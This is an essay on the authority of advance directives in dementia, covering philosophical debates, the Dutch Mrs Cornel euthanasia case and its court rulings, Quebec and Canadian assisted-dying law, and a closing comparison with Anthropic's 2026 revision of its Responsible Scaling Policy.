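In *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin argued that following the directive would also be best for Margo. He distinguished experiential interests, which concern how life feels, such as being warm on a cold day, from critical interests, which concern living by one's convictions about what makes a life good. People can satisfy or frustrate their critical interests without noticing. *Eudaimonia and well-being* (Byers, 2020) gives the real example of Norman Cantor, who writes about directives like Margo's. Cantor believes that living with dementia would conflict with his idea of dignity, however contented he was. He also cares a great deal about how people will remember him after his death.

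Dworkin thinks Margo can no longer form an opinion about her life as a whole, so she has no present view of her critical interests. But she still has those interests, and the directive is her last competent statement of them. Her painting and her mystery novel satisfy only experiential interests, which he considers less important. He compares the last stage of a life to the last scene of a play, which can spoil what came before.

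The comparison is doubtful. Byers questions whether dementia can reduce the value of what someone did earlier. A woman who taught well for forty years still did so, whatever happens to her at eighty. Dworkin could reply that people care how their lives end. That is true, but then the harm lies in frustrating her wish about how her life ends, not in making her forty years of teaching less valuable.

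He also seems to assume that critical interests always outweigh experiential ones. Franklin-Hall finds this implausible, because a tiny gain in someone's critical interests cannot matter more than sparing her intense and prolonged pain.

### What the then-self could not know

The law professor Rebecca Dresser, Dworkin's best-known critic, argued in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives, doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death.

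One of Dresser's reasons is that people sign these directives before they know what dementia will be like for them or what treatments will exist. In a talk summarised in the University of Virginia School of Law's *Dresser*, she also complained that the directives are often brief and vague. Den Hartogh's idea is that an earlier decision binds only if the earlier self was the better judge. That is hard to apply here, because the then-self reasons better but only the now-self knows what her present life is like.

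Rupina is a harder case for Dresser because she knew that some patients are happy, though knowing this may not be enough. Walsh (2020), in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, argues that having dementia is a transformative experience, a term L. A. Paul applies to becoming a parent, and that the preferences it produces are legitimate and deserve weight. The comparison with parenthood is limited because a new parent can remember his old life and compare it with his new one, while Rupina may have lost that ability.

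Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, also argues that the duty to protect people living with disabilities supports legal limits on what directives can control. Someone could accept such limits and still think that a few well-informed people had foreseen their futures correctly.

### What can be good for the now-self

Dresser's other main argument concerns what Margo needs now. In a 1986 article, which Franklin-Hall quotes, Dresser held that the interests of incompetent patients depend on their present physical and mental capacities. Most competent people care about privacy and dignity, but she called it "nonsense" to claim that these affect the well-being of many patients with severe mental impairments.

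Hawkins defends the emphasis on the present with what she calls the non-alienness principle, which holds that something can be good in itself for a person at a given time only if she responds positively to it then, or would if she knew about it. A child who hates broccoli may still benefit from eating it, but only as a means, because it keeps her healthy enough to turn cartwheels, which she enjoys. Rupina's death would not be a means to anything she will later enjoy, and she is afraid of it, so Hawkins concludes that it would not be good for her.

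Someone might answer that death would still be good for the earlier Rupina. Hawkins replies with the story of Fariya, who spent years hoping to publish her poems but then became a literary critic. Fariya now thinks publishing them would damage her career. A friend who published them anyway would harm her, and we don't weigh her earlier wish to publish against her present wishes to reach that conclusion. Hawkins also asks us to imagine a charity worker with a sum of money that would benefit either of two strangers equally. If one of them is dead, the living stranger's claim is obviously far stronger. So even if past selves have interests, it is hard to see why these should outweigh those of a living person.

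Dworkin answers that an early death would make Rupina's life better as a whole, and that this is good for her even now, as she lies ill with pneumonia. Hawkins's principle rules this out only if whatever is good for a person is good for her at some particular time. Dworkin's supporters could deny that, since the shape of a life is not a feature of any single moment in it. As Hawkins acknowledges, they can also explain why Fariya's case is different, because Fariya gave up her old ambition, whereas Rupina gradually forgot her wish to avoid dementia without ever rejecting it.

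Hawkins leaves open whether doctors should follow the directive. If she is right, treatment is best for Rupina, but respect for autonomy might still require doctors to let Rupina die.

### Whether the then-self still exists

Dresser has also suggested that severe dementia may leave a different person in the same body. The directive would then be one person's attempt to refuse treatment for another, and doctors may ignore Margo's instructions because the woman who gave them has gone. Parfit uses a similar idea to opposite effect in his example of the Russian's wife, who thinks she must keep her promise because the young man she made it to has gone. Dresser's use of the idea seems more natural, since people have little authority over strangers' lives.

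Dworkin agrees that many of his conclusions would fail if personal identity did not survive dementia, but he believes it does, even in the most serious cases. Other supporters of directives hold theories of identity on which Margo is still the same individual. As Byers explains, the philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks we are embodied minds, and that a person survives as long as enough of the same brain remains to support consciousness. David DeGrazia thinks we are human animals, so a person survives as long as the living body does.

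Franklin-Hall adds that someone may lose one of her values while keeping so much of her memory and personality that nobody could seriously call her a new person. Her relatives would still need to know whether the lost value matters.

A weaker version of the objection is that the two selves are the same person but have too little in common for one to govern the other. McMahan holds that people have less reason to care about their own future when their psychological links to it are weak. He still supports following the directive of a woman who has devoted her life to creative intellectual work and regards dementia as horribly degrading, because he thinks her earlier, fuller life deserves respect. Ott (2009), in *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, objects that the weak links must also reduce the directive's authority. Ott seems right, because it is hard to see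 why a then-self with little reason to care what happens to the now-self should have a strong claim to decide it.

### Patients who still value things

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska takes a middle position in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She asks whether carers should give priority to a patient's preferences from before dementia or to the patient's current ones. Her answer depends on whether the patient can still value things.

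In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, Jaworska points out that autonomy, as Dworkin describes it, involves both the ability to hold genuine convictions and the ability to act on them in complicated circumstances. A patient in the middle stage of Alzheimer's may be sure that helping others is good but too confused to work out how. Jaworska thinks such a patient's convictions should still guide her care, and that carers should help her act on them.

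Jaworska distinguishes valuing something from merely wanting it. When people value something, they think it would be a mistake to stop valuing it, feel proud or ashamed depending on whether they live up to it, and think it matters apart from the experience it provides. A woman who once prized independence above everything might have refused any treatment that would prolong her life with Alzheimer's. If she no longer cares about independence but values her ties to her family, she now has a strong interest in staying alive. Jaworska thinks that interest should prevail, and that the woman's old values should guide her carers only after she can no longer value anything. Jaworska later lowered the threshold from the ability to value to the ability to care about something in a lasting way.

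Rupina easily meets this threshold. It is less clear whether Margo does, because Firlik's description of her painting and reading could fit either someone who cared deeply about them or someone who just enjoyed them.

Carter considers that Dworkin might reply to Jaworska that the values patients express in advanced dementia are not really theirs, much as we would not hold a man to opinions he formed on a hallucinogenic drug. Only values that belong to a coherent lifelong character would then count as authentic. Carter thinks that few people ever achieve such coherence and that it is not always desirable, since a white supremacist who changes his mind loses nothing worth keeping.

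Carter instead adapts the philosopher John Christman's idea that an attitude is authentic if the person would not feel deeply alienated from it on reflection. Margo can't reflect in this way, so someone else has to imagine her as she is now, dementia included, but with the ability to reflect. Carter concludes that she would disown the directive because she is always content, and that doctors should overrule it if the treatment is harmless. An alcoholic who asks his partner to keep the key to his wine cooler is different because his craving, unlike Margo's dementia, will pass, and he will then repudiate it.

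This makes much depend on whether a condition is permanent. If the sirens' song never ended, Ulysses would want to go to the meadow for the rest of his life, and by Carter's test that wish would apparently be authentic. Also, if we imagine Margo able to reflect, she might start worrying again about how her life will end. Carter grants that this is conceivable but dismisses it because the real Margo has no such worry. So imagining her reflection adds little to the observation that she is happy.

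Carter's practical advice is more convincing. People should put their reasons in their directives, so that doctors can tell which reasons still apply. Suppose Margo had refused resuscitation only because she did not want to live with dementia. Her present happiness would count against following that instruction. But if she had also written that resuscitation might break her ribs and would probably fail if she was frail, doctors should respect her refusal, because nothing suggests that she has become less averse to pain.

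### Lost values and revised values

Franklin-Hall begins with less dramatic cases. Ms Bell has fairly advanced dementia and lives at home with the help of carers. Her daughter Claire notices that some family heirlooms are missing and suspects the carers, but finds out that her mother has been giving the heirlooms to neighbours and friends, and takes great joy in it. Ms Bell used to think it very important to keep them in the family, but when Claire reminds her, she usually makes a joke and changes the subject. Ms Henderson gave a tenth of her income to her church for many years and meant to do so for the rest of her life, but because of dementia she no longer understands that commitment at all.

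Franklin-Hall argues that a person's present values normally prevail over her past ones because values are partly beliefs about what is good for one's life, and a person can correct her beliefs. If we kept counting a belief she had corrected, we would not be taking seriously that she had made up her mind. He does not think present values prevail because people always grow wiser, since their judgement sometimes gets worse.

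This reason applies only if the person is "answerable" for the change, meaning that it would make sense to ask her why her view is different now. She must be able to understand and appreciate what she used to value, and to reconsider it. If she can, and no longer holds the value, she has revised it, and it no longer helps determine what is good for her. If she can't, she has only lost it. Franklin-Hall quotes the philosopher Dennis McKerlie, who wrote of such a patient that she "did not change her mind, the disease changed her mind". Franklin-Hall treats a lost value as her last authentic verdict on the matter, so it still counts. He calls this view the Revision Model.

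A person can revise a value without thinking hard about it. Someone who lets her ideals fade while busy with other things is still answerable, provided she could have reconsidered them. The Russian heir therefore revised his socialism, even if he barely noticed. Franklin-Hall also imagines Don, who meant to stay a bachelor but is now happily married with a child and finds his old outlook alien. Don can still see what was attractive about having no family responsibilities, so he has revised his view. Even a woman with total amnesia could revise her old values if she could reconsider the reasons for them once someone told her what they were.

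Holding a value takes more than understanding an idea in the abstract, because people also use their emotions to decide what matters. Franklin-Hall's Mr Amato used to think privacy essential to dignity, but he now walks around his care home half-dressed. He may still know what privacy is, but if he can no longer feel any of his old concern for it, he has lost the value.

Ms Henderson's commitment to her church is also a lost value, so continuing her donations would still be good for her in one respect. Ms Bell's case is less certain. She may change the subject because she no longer understands why the heirlooms mattered, or because she still understands and is tired of hearing about it. Claire would have to talk to her, probably more than once, before deciding which. Franklin-Hall warns that a diagnosis of dementia is not enough to decide this.

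His 2023 principle for Ulysses contracts depended on which values remain attributable to a person, and the Revision Model makes this more definite. A value remains attributable to someone if she never had a proper chance to give it up, not just because she once held it deeply.

### Why he rejects the other views

Dworkin and Jaworska disagree about how much ability a patient must keep for her present outlook to prevail, but both think her past values become relevant only when she falls below that threshold. Franklin-Hall objects that neither explains why past values should count below this threshold but not above it.

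Ms Henderson's donations might not interfere with anything she cares about now. Yet on Jaworska's view, whether they are good for her depends on whether she still cares about something else, such as music or her cat. Franklin-Hall thinks it should depend instead on her relation to the church and to her old commitment.

Ms Bell's case raises another problem. Suppose that at 85 she no longer cares about keeping the heirlooms in the family but loves making people happy, and that by 88 she can no longer care about anything. On Jaworska's view, her old wish is irrelevant at 85 and counts again at 88. Claire might even foresee this and feel obliged to lock up the heirlooms three years early. Dworkin largely avoids this problem because he turns to past values sooner, but he does so by denying that her present pleasure in giving is a critical interest.

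| | Does keeping the heirlooms in the family matter for Ms Bell at 85? | Does it matter at 88? | How does her wish to please people at 85 count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresser | No | No | As a present interest |
| Dworkin | Yes, if she can no longer judge her life as a whole | Yes | As an experiential interest only |
| Jaworska | No | Yes | As a value or concern that decides the matter |
| Franklin-Hall | Yes, if she lost the value and did not revise it | Yes, on the same condition | As a present interest to weigh against the old one |

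The Revision Model avoids these oddities by considering each value separately. A retired scholar may no longer understand his research but enjoy being with his family more than ever. His relatives can finish his last book and visit him often.

Franklin-Hall still has to answer Hawkins, who thinks that something cannot be good for a person if she does not respond positively to it. Franklin-Hall imagines Jay, who abandoned his family years ago and now longs for his daughter to forgive him. She leaves a message forgiving him, but he is so ill that it only annoys him, and he dies without recovering. By Hawkins's principle, her forgiveness did not benefit him. Franklin-Hall thinks it did, because Jay's irritation came from his illness and did not reflect what he really thought. If we may look past an illness to find Jay's real view, he says, it is only "a short step" to looking past dementia.

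The step seems longer than that. Jay still has a hidden wish for forgiveness, which would resurface if Jay felt better for an hour. Ms Henderson has no hidden wish to support her church. To show that her donations still benefit her, Franklin-Hall needs his separate argument that only a genuine revision can end a value's authority. That argument explains well why we should not treat her as having changed her mind, but it is less clear that it shows a benefit to her. Someone could continue the donations simply out of respect for the woman she was. Franklin-Hall says he is happy to speak of interests of another kind if readers prefer not to speak of well-being.

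### A contented patient with a fatal directive

Franklin-Hall chose everyday cases because questions of life and death raise further moral and public policy issues. He says his conclusions are relevant to those debates but will not settle them. Still, we can apply the model to Rupina and see how well it fits her case.

Margo's carers should first find out whether she can still understand her old objection to dementia. They might tell her that she once thought it would spoil the end of her life, and ask what she thinks now. If she understands this and says she was wrong, she has revised her view, and the directive no longer expresses her values. She might be able to do this even if she could no longer write such a directive herself.

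Suppose she can't follow it. Her objection is then a lost value and still counts for something, though some lost values deserve little weight. Franklin-Hall would discount one that rested on a false prediction, such as a belief that everyone with dementia is miserable. He would also discount, or even set aside, a very unreasonable one. His example is Friedrich, who despised old people and thought his own simple concerns would deserve no attention once he was old. Rupina made no false prediction about her mood, and she need not have despised anyone, so her old objection probably still has some weight.

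Her carers must then weigh it against her enjoyment of life and her fear of dying. Franklin-Hall proposes an imaginary conversation for such conflicts. We picture the patient as she was just before her illness, sitting with us and watching her present self with sympathy. We tell her she is about to take that person's place and ask what she wants for that person. Franklin-Hall admits that this gives the then-self some priority, but he sees no alternative because only she can consider both points of view.

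The earlier Rupina might see herself laughing in the garden and tell the doctors to use the antibiotics. Or she might say she had always known she could be happy like this and still does not want it. Her relatives have to invent her reply, and their own grief, exhaustion or hopes of an inheritance may influence it. If they are wrong, Rupina could lose a life she enjoys, which is a greater loss than the vases the family would lose if Claire guessed wrongly about the heirlooms.

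The two cases also differ in whether a compromise is possible. Claire could keep the most important heirlooms and give her mother other things to hand out. Ms Henderson's relatives can pay the church without disturbing her day. But if the doctors withhold antibiotics, they sacrifice everything Rupina now cares about for one past concern, and she will be frightened while it happens. The Revision Model gives her old objection some weight, but not a veto. If we consider only her interests, the case for treating her is stronger.

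A strict right to control one's own life could still favour the directive, though Franklin-Hall does not discuss it. Dworkin's argument for this right is strongest when the person will recover and have to live with the result, and seems weaker when she will never recover. Dworkin also accepts that doctors may have good reasons to treat a patient who begs to live.

We should also check that we are not siding with the now-self just because she wants to live. Jaworska describes a Mr O'Connor, a deeply religious man who thought it completely unacceptable to refuse life-saving treatment. Alzheimer's has worn away most of his beliefs, and he is now grieving for his wife and says he is ready to die. If the now-self always prevailed, his doctors should withhold antibiotics from him as readily as they give them to Rupina. Many people would hesitate. They may think his old faith still counts for something,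 as Franklin-Hall does, or they may prefer to keep patients alive. People who hesitate for the second reason would treat both patients, but not because either self had more authority.

### How dementia differs from the sirens and the heir

The crew was justified in keeping Ulysses tied up because he still wanted to get home to Ithaca. That justification doesn't apply to following Rupina's directive, because she no longer has the wish it would serve. She also won't become clear-headed again and thank her doctors for ignoring what she says now. She has lost much of her ability to reason, but when she says she is afraid to die, she isn't making a mistake by standards she still holds.

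Rupina also differs from the middle-aged Russian. He understood socialism and rejected it, so his wife had no reason to give his old ideals authority over him. Rupina never had the chance to make such a choice. But her love of company and her fear of death may be as sincere as anything he felt, and she doesn't need a theory of the good life to have them.

The same patient may also be in different positions on different matters. Suppose a woman with dementia still longs to see her grandchildren but refuses the pills that keep her well enough for their visits, because she thinks the nurse is poisoning her. Her earlier instruction to give her the pills serves a wish she still has, as the ropes did for Ulysses. She may also understand her old plan to leave her savings to a museum but now prefer to spend them on the visits. She has then changed her mind, like the Russian, and her family should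 accept it. But if she has forgotten why she gave money to her church, she has neither changed her mind nor kept the wish. Her old commitment is then a good reason to continue the donations while she can afford them, but not to give up the visits for them.

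## The Dutch euthanasia case: acting on a directive after the patient has changed

Dworkin invented Margo's directive, and Hawkins invented Rupina, but in 2016 a Dutch doctor had to decide what to do about a real directive. The case occupied review bodies and courts until 2020. The patient was a 74-year-old woman with severe dementia. Wijsbek and Nys (2022) give her the pseudonym Mrs Cornel in *On the Authority of Advance Directives for People with Severe Dementia*. She had asked a doctor to end her life, whereas Margo, in Dworkin's example, had only refused treatment. Mrs Cornel was also unhappy much of the time.

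### What she wrote and what she said later

Mrs Cornel's mother had dementia and spent her last twelve years in a nursing home, and two of her brothers died of Alzheimer's. When Mrs Cornel learned in 2012 that she had Alzheimer's too, she wrote a directive asking for euthanasia once she could no longer live at home with her husband, while she was still "passably conscious". She definitely did not want to go into an institution for old people with dementia. The document is a kind of Ulysses contract because she also signed a standard clause accepting that a doctor might act on the request even though she might have changed her mind had she been fully conscious.

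In January 2015 she revised the directive, and her family doctor was convinced that she was still competent. The new version asked for euthanasia "when I deem the time is right". Buijsen points out in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* that she also changed the last sentence, so that euthanasia would take place "at my request". Someone with severe dementia can neither judge that the time is right nor make the request, so the new wording could make the directive lapse just when she needed it. Buijsen considers the change a mystery, but Wijsbek and Nys think she may have been following medical policy, since the Royal Dutch Medical Association then required patients to confirm their wish beforehand and a geriatrician had told her so.

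Over the following year, she told her family doctor several times that she would want euthanasia if she had to enter a nursing home, but she never asked him to carry it out. At home she often said she wanted to die, always adding "but not now".

Mrs Cornel entered a nursing home in March 2016, against her stated wishes. She no longer recognised herself in the mirror and mistook other residents for her husband. She had worked in schools all her life, so she gave the residents tasks as if they were her pupils. When staff intervened, she hit and bit them. At night she banged on doors looking for her husband. She was calm most mornings, and one doctor found her cheerful, but she was mostly anxious, angry or in despair. She told the staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. Yet when the geriatrician, Marinou Arends, asked whether she should help her die, Mrs Cornel looked bewildered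 and said that would be going too far. Arends asked three times, and Mrs Cornel never said yes.

Arends observed Mrs Cornel for a month and consulted the family, the nursing staff and two independent doctors, who all agreed that she was suffering unbearably and that her directive applied. On the day, Arends secretly put a sedative in her coffee so that she would not panic or resist, and later injected more because she was still half awake. Mrs Cornel half rose while Arends was injecting the coma-inducing drug. According to Wijsbek and Nys, her son-in-law gently laid her back, whereas Buijsen writes that her family helped to hold her down. Arends then gave her the rest of the drug. Arends reported that the patient had resisted physically, but she took the movement for a reflex, and an anaesthetist later agreed.

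### What the courts decided

The regional review committee, which assesses euthanasia cases after doctors report them, found that Arends had broken the rules. It thought the two versions of the directive contradicted each other, and that she should have been cautious because death is irreversible. It also thought that when Mrs Cornel tried to sit up, Arends should have stopped and considered whether this was a refusal.

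A disciplinary board then reprimanded Arends. She had told the board that she would have gone ahead even if Mrs Cornel had said she did not want euthanasia. The board replied that people with dementia keep the right to refuse, and that Arends should at least have tried to discuss her plan with Mrs Cornel. A higher board reduced the reprimand to a warning.

Prosecutors charged Arends with ending a life on request or, alternatively, with murder. She was the first doctor to face trial in this way since the Dutch Euthanasia Act came into force in 2002. The prosecutors asked the court not to punish her, and the District Court in The Hague cleared her in 2019. It reasoned that if Mrs Cornel had wanted euthanasia only while she could choose the moment herself, her directive would only have announced that she would make a request later. The court also held that doctors have no legal duty to ask an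 incompetent patient to confirm her directive, since this would make directives pointless.

The prosecutors did not appeal, but the procurator general took both the criminal and disciplinary cases to the Supreme Court to get the law clarified. According to the Dutch Supreme Court's *Procurator General of the Supreme Court brings appeal in cassation*, doctors had become uncertain because the leading opinion in their profession seemed stricter than the Act.

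In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court (2020) upheld the District Court's reasoning, holding that a written request can replace a spoken one when advanced dementia has left a patient unable to express her will, provided that she specifically requested euthanasia for that situation. Doctors may interpret an unclear directive using other evidence of what the patient intended, so inconsistencies about timing did not invalidate Mrs Cornel's directive.

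The Court treated a patient's later words and behaviour mainly as evidence about her condition. They can rule out euthanasia if they show that she is not in the state her directive describes. But Buijsen explains that once she can no longer form a will on the matter, the Court does not automatically treat what she says as withdrawing her request. The waiver rule therefore stops applying when she loses the capacity to decide, and a protest after that does not by itself prevent euthanasia. The Court also allowed doctors to sedate a patient before euthanasia if she might behave unpredictably.

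The Court left most of the difficult judgements to doctors. They must interpret the directive and decide whether the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. The Court said they had reason to consult two independent colleagues. They may also refuse, because no Dutch patient has a right to euthanasia. The suffering requirement would protect a patient like Margo, since a doctor could not lawfully end her life while she was content, whatever she had written.

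The Court also set aside the disciplinary warning. But according to the Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020), a ruling of this kind has no legal consequences for the parties, so the lower decisions still apply to them.

Buijsen objects that the Act covers patients who are "no longer capable of expressing" their will, which read literally means only those in a deep coma. He also criticises the Court for relying on parliamentary papers from twenty years earlier and ignoring human rights law, which obliges states to protect vulnerable people who cannot decide freely. The second objection is stronger than the first, because the literal reading would make directives useless to nearly everyone with dementia, and Parliament had explicitly meant to include them.

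### Whether the patient is someone else

Wijsbek and Nys think Arends acted rightly, though they sympathise with people who feel that killing a conscious patient who doesn't know what is happening "smacks of murder". They first consider the objection that the woman who wrote the directive no longer existed.

They accept that, by Parfit's account, Mrs Cornel was no longer the same person, because she had almost no memories linking her to her past. She may not have been a person at all, since she had lost so much of her reason, memory and autonomy. But they hold that she was still the same human being. Otherwise, a new individual would come into existence whenever a person ceased to exist through severe dementia, which seems absurd. They also hold that her directive was about what would happen to that human being.

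They make Parfit's test of identity stricter than it is. He requires only a chain of overlapping psychological links, and a slow illness might not break it. Kollisch, Santulli and Bernat (2021), in *The Limits of Advance Directives in Maintaining Autonomy*, also think that a patient remains the same person throughout the illness, and that any line between an earlier and a later person would be arbitrary.

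Wijsbek and Nys have shown that the directive was about the right patient, but the best objection to their view is that having the same body does not explain why the directive has authority or why her doctor should follow it. A person's right to decide about her own future seems to depend on more than sharing a body with her future self, and Ott's argument about weak psychological links still applies. If the now-self is no longer a person, we might even think she needs protection from the then-self, as a young child needs protection from other people's plans.

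### Whether a healthy person can foresee life with dementia

People who fall ill or become disabled often come to rate their lives higher than they had predicted, a change known as response shift. Kollisch and colleagues observe that older people are often content with a quality of life they once considered intolerable. Dresser warns in *Advance Care Planning* that people tend to overestimate how much illness will harm their well-being. This mistake differs from the end of history illusion, which is about how much people expect to change.

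Wijsbek and Nys answer that some people with dementia are happy but many are not, and that it is reasonable to plan for what is likely. We can also learn about dementia by talking to people in its earlier stages and watching those in its later ones. Mrs Cornel had watched her mother for twelve years. She correctly predicted that a nursing home would make her miserable, so response shift is not a good objection to her directive.

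It could still be a good objection to someone else's, depending on what causes the shift. Suppose a woman of fifty predicts that she would rate life in a wheelchair at 3 out of 10. At sixty she uses a wheelchair and rates her life at 7. There are at least three possible explanations:

- At fifty, she forgot how much she would still have, such as her friends and her garden. If she had known, she would have predicted 7. She has corrected an error.
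- She predicted her daily life accurately, but has stopped caring about mountaineering and now cares more about her grandchildren. At fifty, she would have said 3 even if she had known everything. Her values have changed.
- She now compares herself with other patients instead of with her younger self. She is using the scale differently, and the higher number shows neither a mistake nor a change of values.

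If she corrected an error, she has no reason to bind herself to the earlier judgement, because she would have given it up then had she known the facts. If her values changed, her earlier self could object as the young Russian did. But she can still understand what she used to love about mountains, so her present values should prevail. Neither explanation would justify holding her to a directive she wrote at fifty.

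Dementia is different because the patient may be unable to reconsider anything. Wijsbek and Nys quote the ethicist Ron Berghmans, who wrote that by the time you would change your mind, "you don't have enough mind left to change". They also quote den Hartogh, whose view is close to Franklin-Hall's Revision Model. He says that Saul, the persecutor of Christians who became the apostle Paul, rejected his old values, whereas the values of a patient with dementia have only "disappeared beyond the horizon".

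Some directives, like Rupina's, don't depend on a prediction of misery. Den Hartogh says that the prospect of being happy with the Teletubbies, a television programme for toddlers, would be the height of the horror for him, so telling him that patients are often content wouldn't correct any mistake.

The strongest reply is that a patient may change her mind well before she loses the ability to reconsider. She may find each stage more bearable than she expected and keep putting off euthanasia, without ever rewriting her directive. By the time anyone consults it, she can no longer explain that she changed her mind. Mrs Cornel's "but not now" could be evidence of this, although it could equally mean that she still wanted euthanasia later, as she told her family doctor. Doctors could reduce the uncertainty by regularly asking patients who are still competent whether they stand by their directives.

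### Whether the former self has authority over the present one

Wijsbek and Nys agree with Dworkin that a person's critical interests survive after she can no longer think about them. But they distinguish between refusing treatment and requesting death. They argue that treating someone against her earlier refusal violates her autonomy, while declining to kill her does not, because nobody has a right to be killed. On their view, Margo's doctors should respect a refusal of antibiotics, but her autonomy would not oblige them to give her a lethal injection.

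Wijsbek and Nys add that experiential interests give a patient no reason to go on living unless she once made them part of her critical interests. That seems too strong, because if pleasant days are good for Margo, ending her life deprives her of something good, whether or not she can imagine next week. They admit that a contented patient with a euthanasia directive would pose a painful dilemma for her doctor.

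They think Arends faced no such dilemma, because Mrs Cornel was suffering. Respecting her old wishes and relieving her present misery both favoured euthanasia.

The best objection concerns Mrs Cornel's three answers to Arends. If a request for euthanasia only permits a doctor to act, it matters a great deal whether the patient still gives that permission. Wijsbek and Nys reply that whatever Mrs Cornel said, she did not understand what euthanasia was. But someone who cannot understand euthanasia may still want not to die. Arends also cannot count Mrs Cornel's daily remarks about wanting to die as a competent request while dismissing her answers as confusion. Arends could fairly use both as evidence of how Mrs Cornel felt, but they conflict.

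Mrs Cornel resembles Ulysses in that she still had the concern behind her directive. She had dreaded living apart from her husband, and in the nursing home she spent her nights searching for him. Acting on her directive therefore did not impose a value that no longer meant anything to her, as acting on Rupina's would have done. But at night she wanted her husband, not death. Her surviving wish supports euthanasia only if nothing else could relieve her distress. The review committee accepted that Arends could reasonably conclude that nothing else would, because Mrs Cornel's husband could no longer look after her at home and could not live with her in the nursing home.

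### How often doctors act on such requests

Dutch doctors rarely end the life of a patient who can no longer confirm her request. According to Buijsen, doctors notified the review committees of 947 cases of euthanasia for dementia from 2012 to 2019, and only 14 of these rested on a written directive. The latest annual report of the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie, *Jaarverslag 2025*, records 499 dementia cases among 10,341 notifications in 2025. All but seven of the 499 patients were still competent to request euthanasia. The committees judged eleven directive-based cases that year, including four left over from 2024. The Supreme Court's ruling does not seem to have raised the proportion of dementia cases that rest on a directive, which was about 1.5% in the earlier period and 1.4% in 2025.

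Doctors' reluctance may explain much of this. Kollisch and colleagues cite a survey in which 60% of Dutch citizens thought euthanasia by directive should be available to people with dementia, while fewer than a quarter of doctors were willing to perform it. Someone who writes a directive therefore cannot count on finding a doctor who will carry it out.

Quebec has allowed advance requests for medical assistance in dying since 30 October 2024. A person may make one only after being diagnosed with a serious and incurable illness that leads to incapacity to consent to care (Commission sur les soins de fin de vie, *Rapport annuel d’activités*, 2025). Under the Dutch Act, by contrast, a healthy person can write a directive decades in advance. People making a request in Quebec at least know which disease they are planning for, though they may still predict their future badly. Requests also go into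 a public register, so doctors need not depend on the family to produce them.

The register held 1,110 advance requests on 3 July 2025, according to the MSSS's *Demande d’accès aux documents* (2025), a reply from Quebec's health ministry. By 31 October, a year after the law took effect, it held 1,752, according to the Gouvernement du Québec's *Nombre de directives médicales anticipées (DMA)* (2025). Both figures are for requests, not deaths. Quebec's health institutions could not yet give the Commission data on advance requests for its report on the year to March 2025.

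Canada's federal law is stricter. According to the Government of Canada, the Criminal Code requires patients to be able to consent immediately before an assisted death. The only exception is for people close to death whom assessors have already found eligible and who have a date for the procedure. *Dementia doctors, provinces differ on question of advance consent in MAID* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the federal government was preparing a bill to allow advance requests. Two provinces disagreed sharply in the continuing debate about what counts as true consent from someone with dementia.

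## Anthropic's safety policy: commitments revised by the people who made them

A company that binds itself can usually revise its commitments later, whereas someone who writes an advance directive expects to lose that ability. In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in which it promised to hold back more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026, with many of the same people still in charge, Anthropic dropped that promise.

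### What the 2023 policy required

The policy consisted of if-then commitments, which are promises to adopt specific safeguards, or to pause, if an AI system reaches a specific capability. One trigger was a model good enough at biology to help someone make dangerous weapons, according to Anthropic's announcement of the revision (2026). Anthropic would then need stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because Anthropic did not yet know what safeguards such powerful models would need.

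Anthropic promised to wait if a model was about to cross a threshold before the safeguards were ready: "We commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique of the revision, quotes the passage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

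Anthropic could get out of a commitment by amending the policy, as it had always reserved the right to do, or by using an escape clause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, describe how that clause broadened. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would then have to make a case to the US government for regulation.

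By Elster's conditions, this was mild self-binding. Anthropic could still go ahead without safeguards, but doing so would be embarrassing, as smoking again would be for someone who has told his friends he has quit. Holden Karnofsky, who helped the evaluation non-profit METR devise such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in 2025, says that embarrassment was the intended mechanism. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the idea never depended on ironclad commitments.

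### What changed in February 2026

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Anthropic would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time | No commitment to pause |
| ASL-3 protections | In place since May 2025 | Anthropic will maintain them whatever its rivals do |
| Security against theft by states | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
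| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic would have to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No such threshold, only a higher one for AI that doubles the pace of progress |
| Publication | Reports on particular models and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a Roadmap of public but non-binding safety goals |

The first of Anthropic's three reasons was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Yet passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, and by the time anyone finished a slower laboratory study, more powerful models were available. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but evidence this unclear was unlikely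 to do so.

Anthropic's second reason was that governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Its third was that no company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes its highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

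Williams and Freund point out that the starting point also changed, though less obviously. Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards, which it could weaken if its rivals did not match them. It now promises weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It might end up with the same safeguards under either rule, but under the old one it had to justify doing less.

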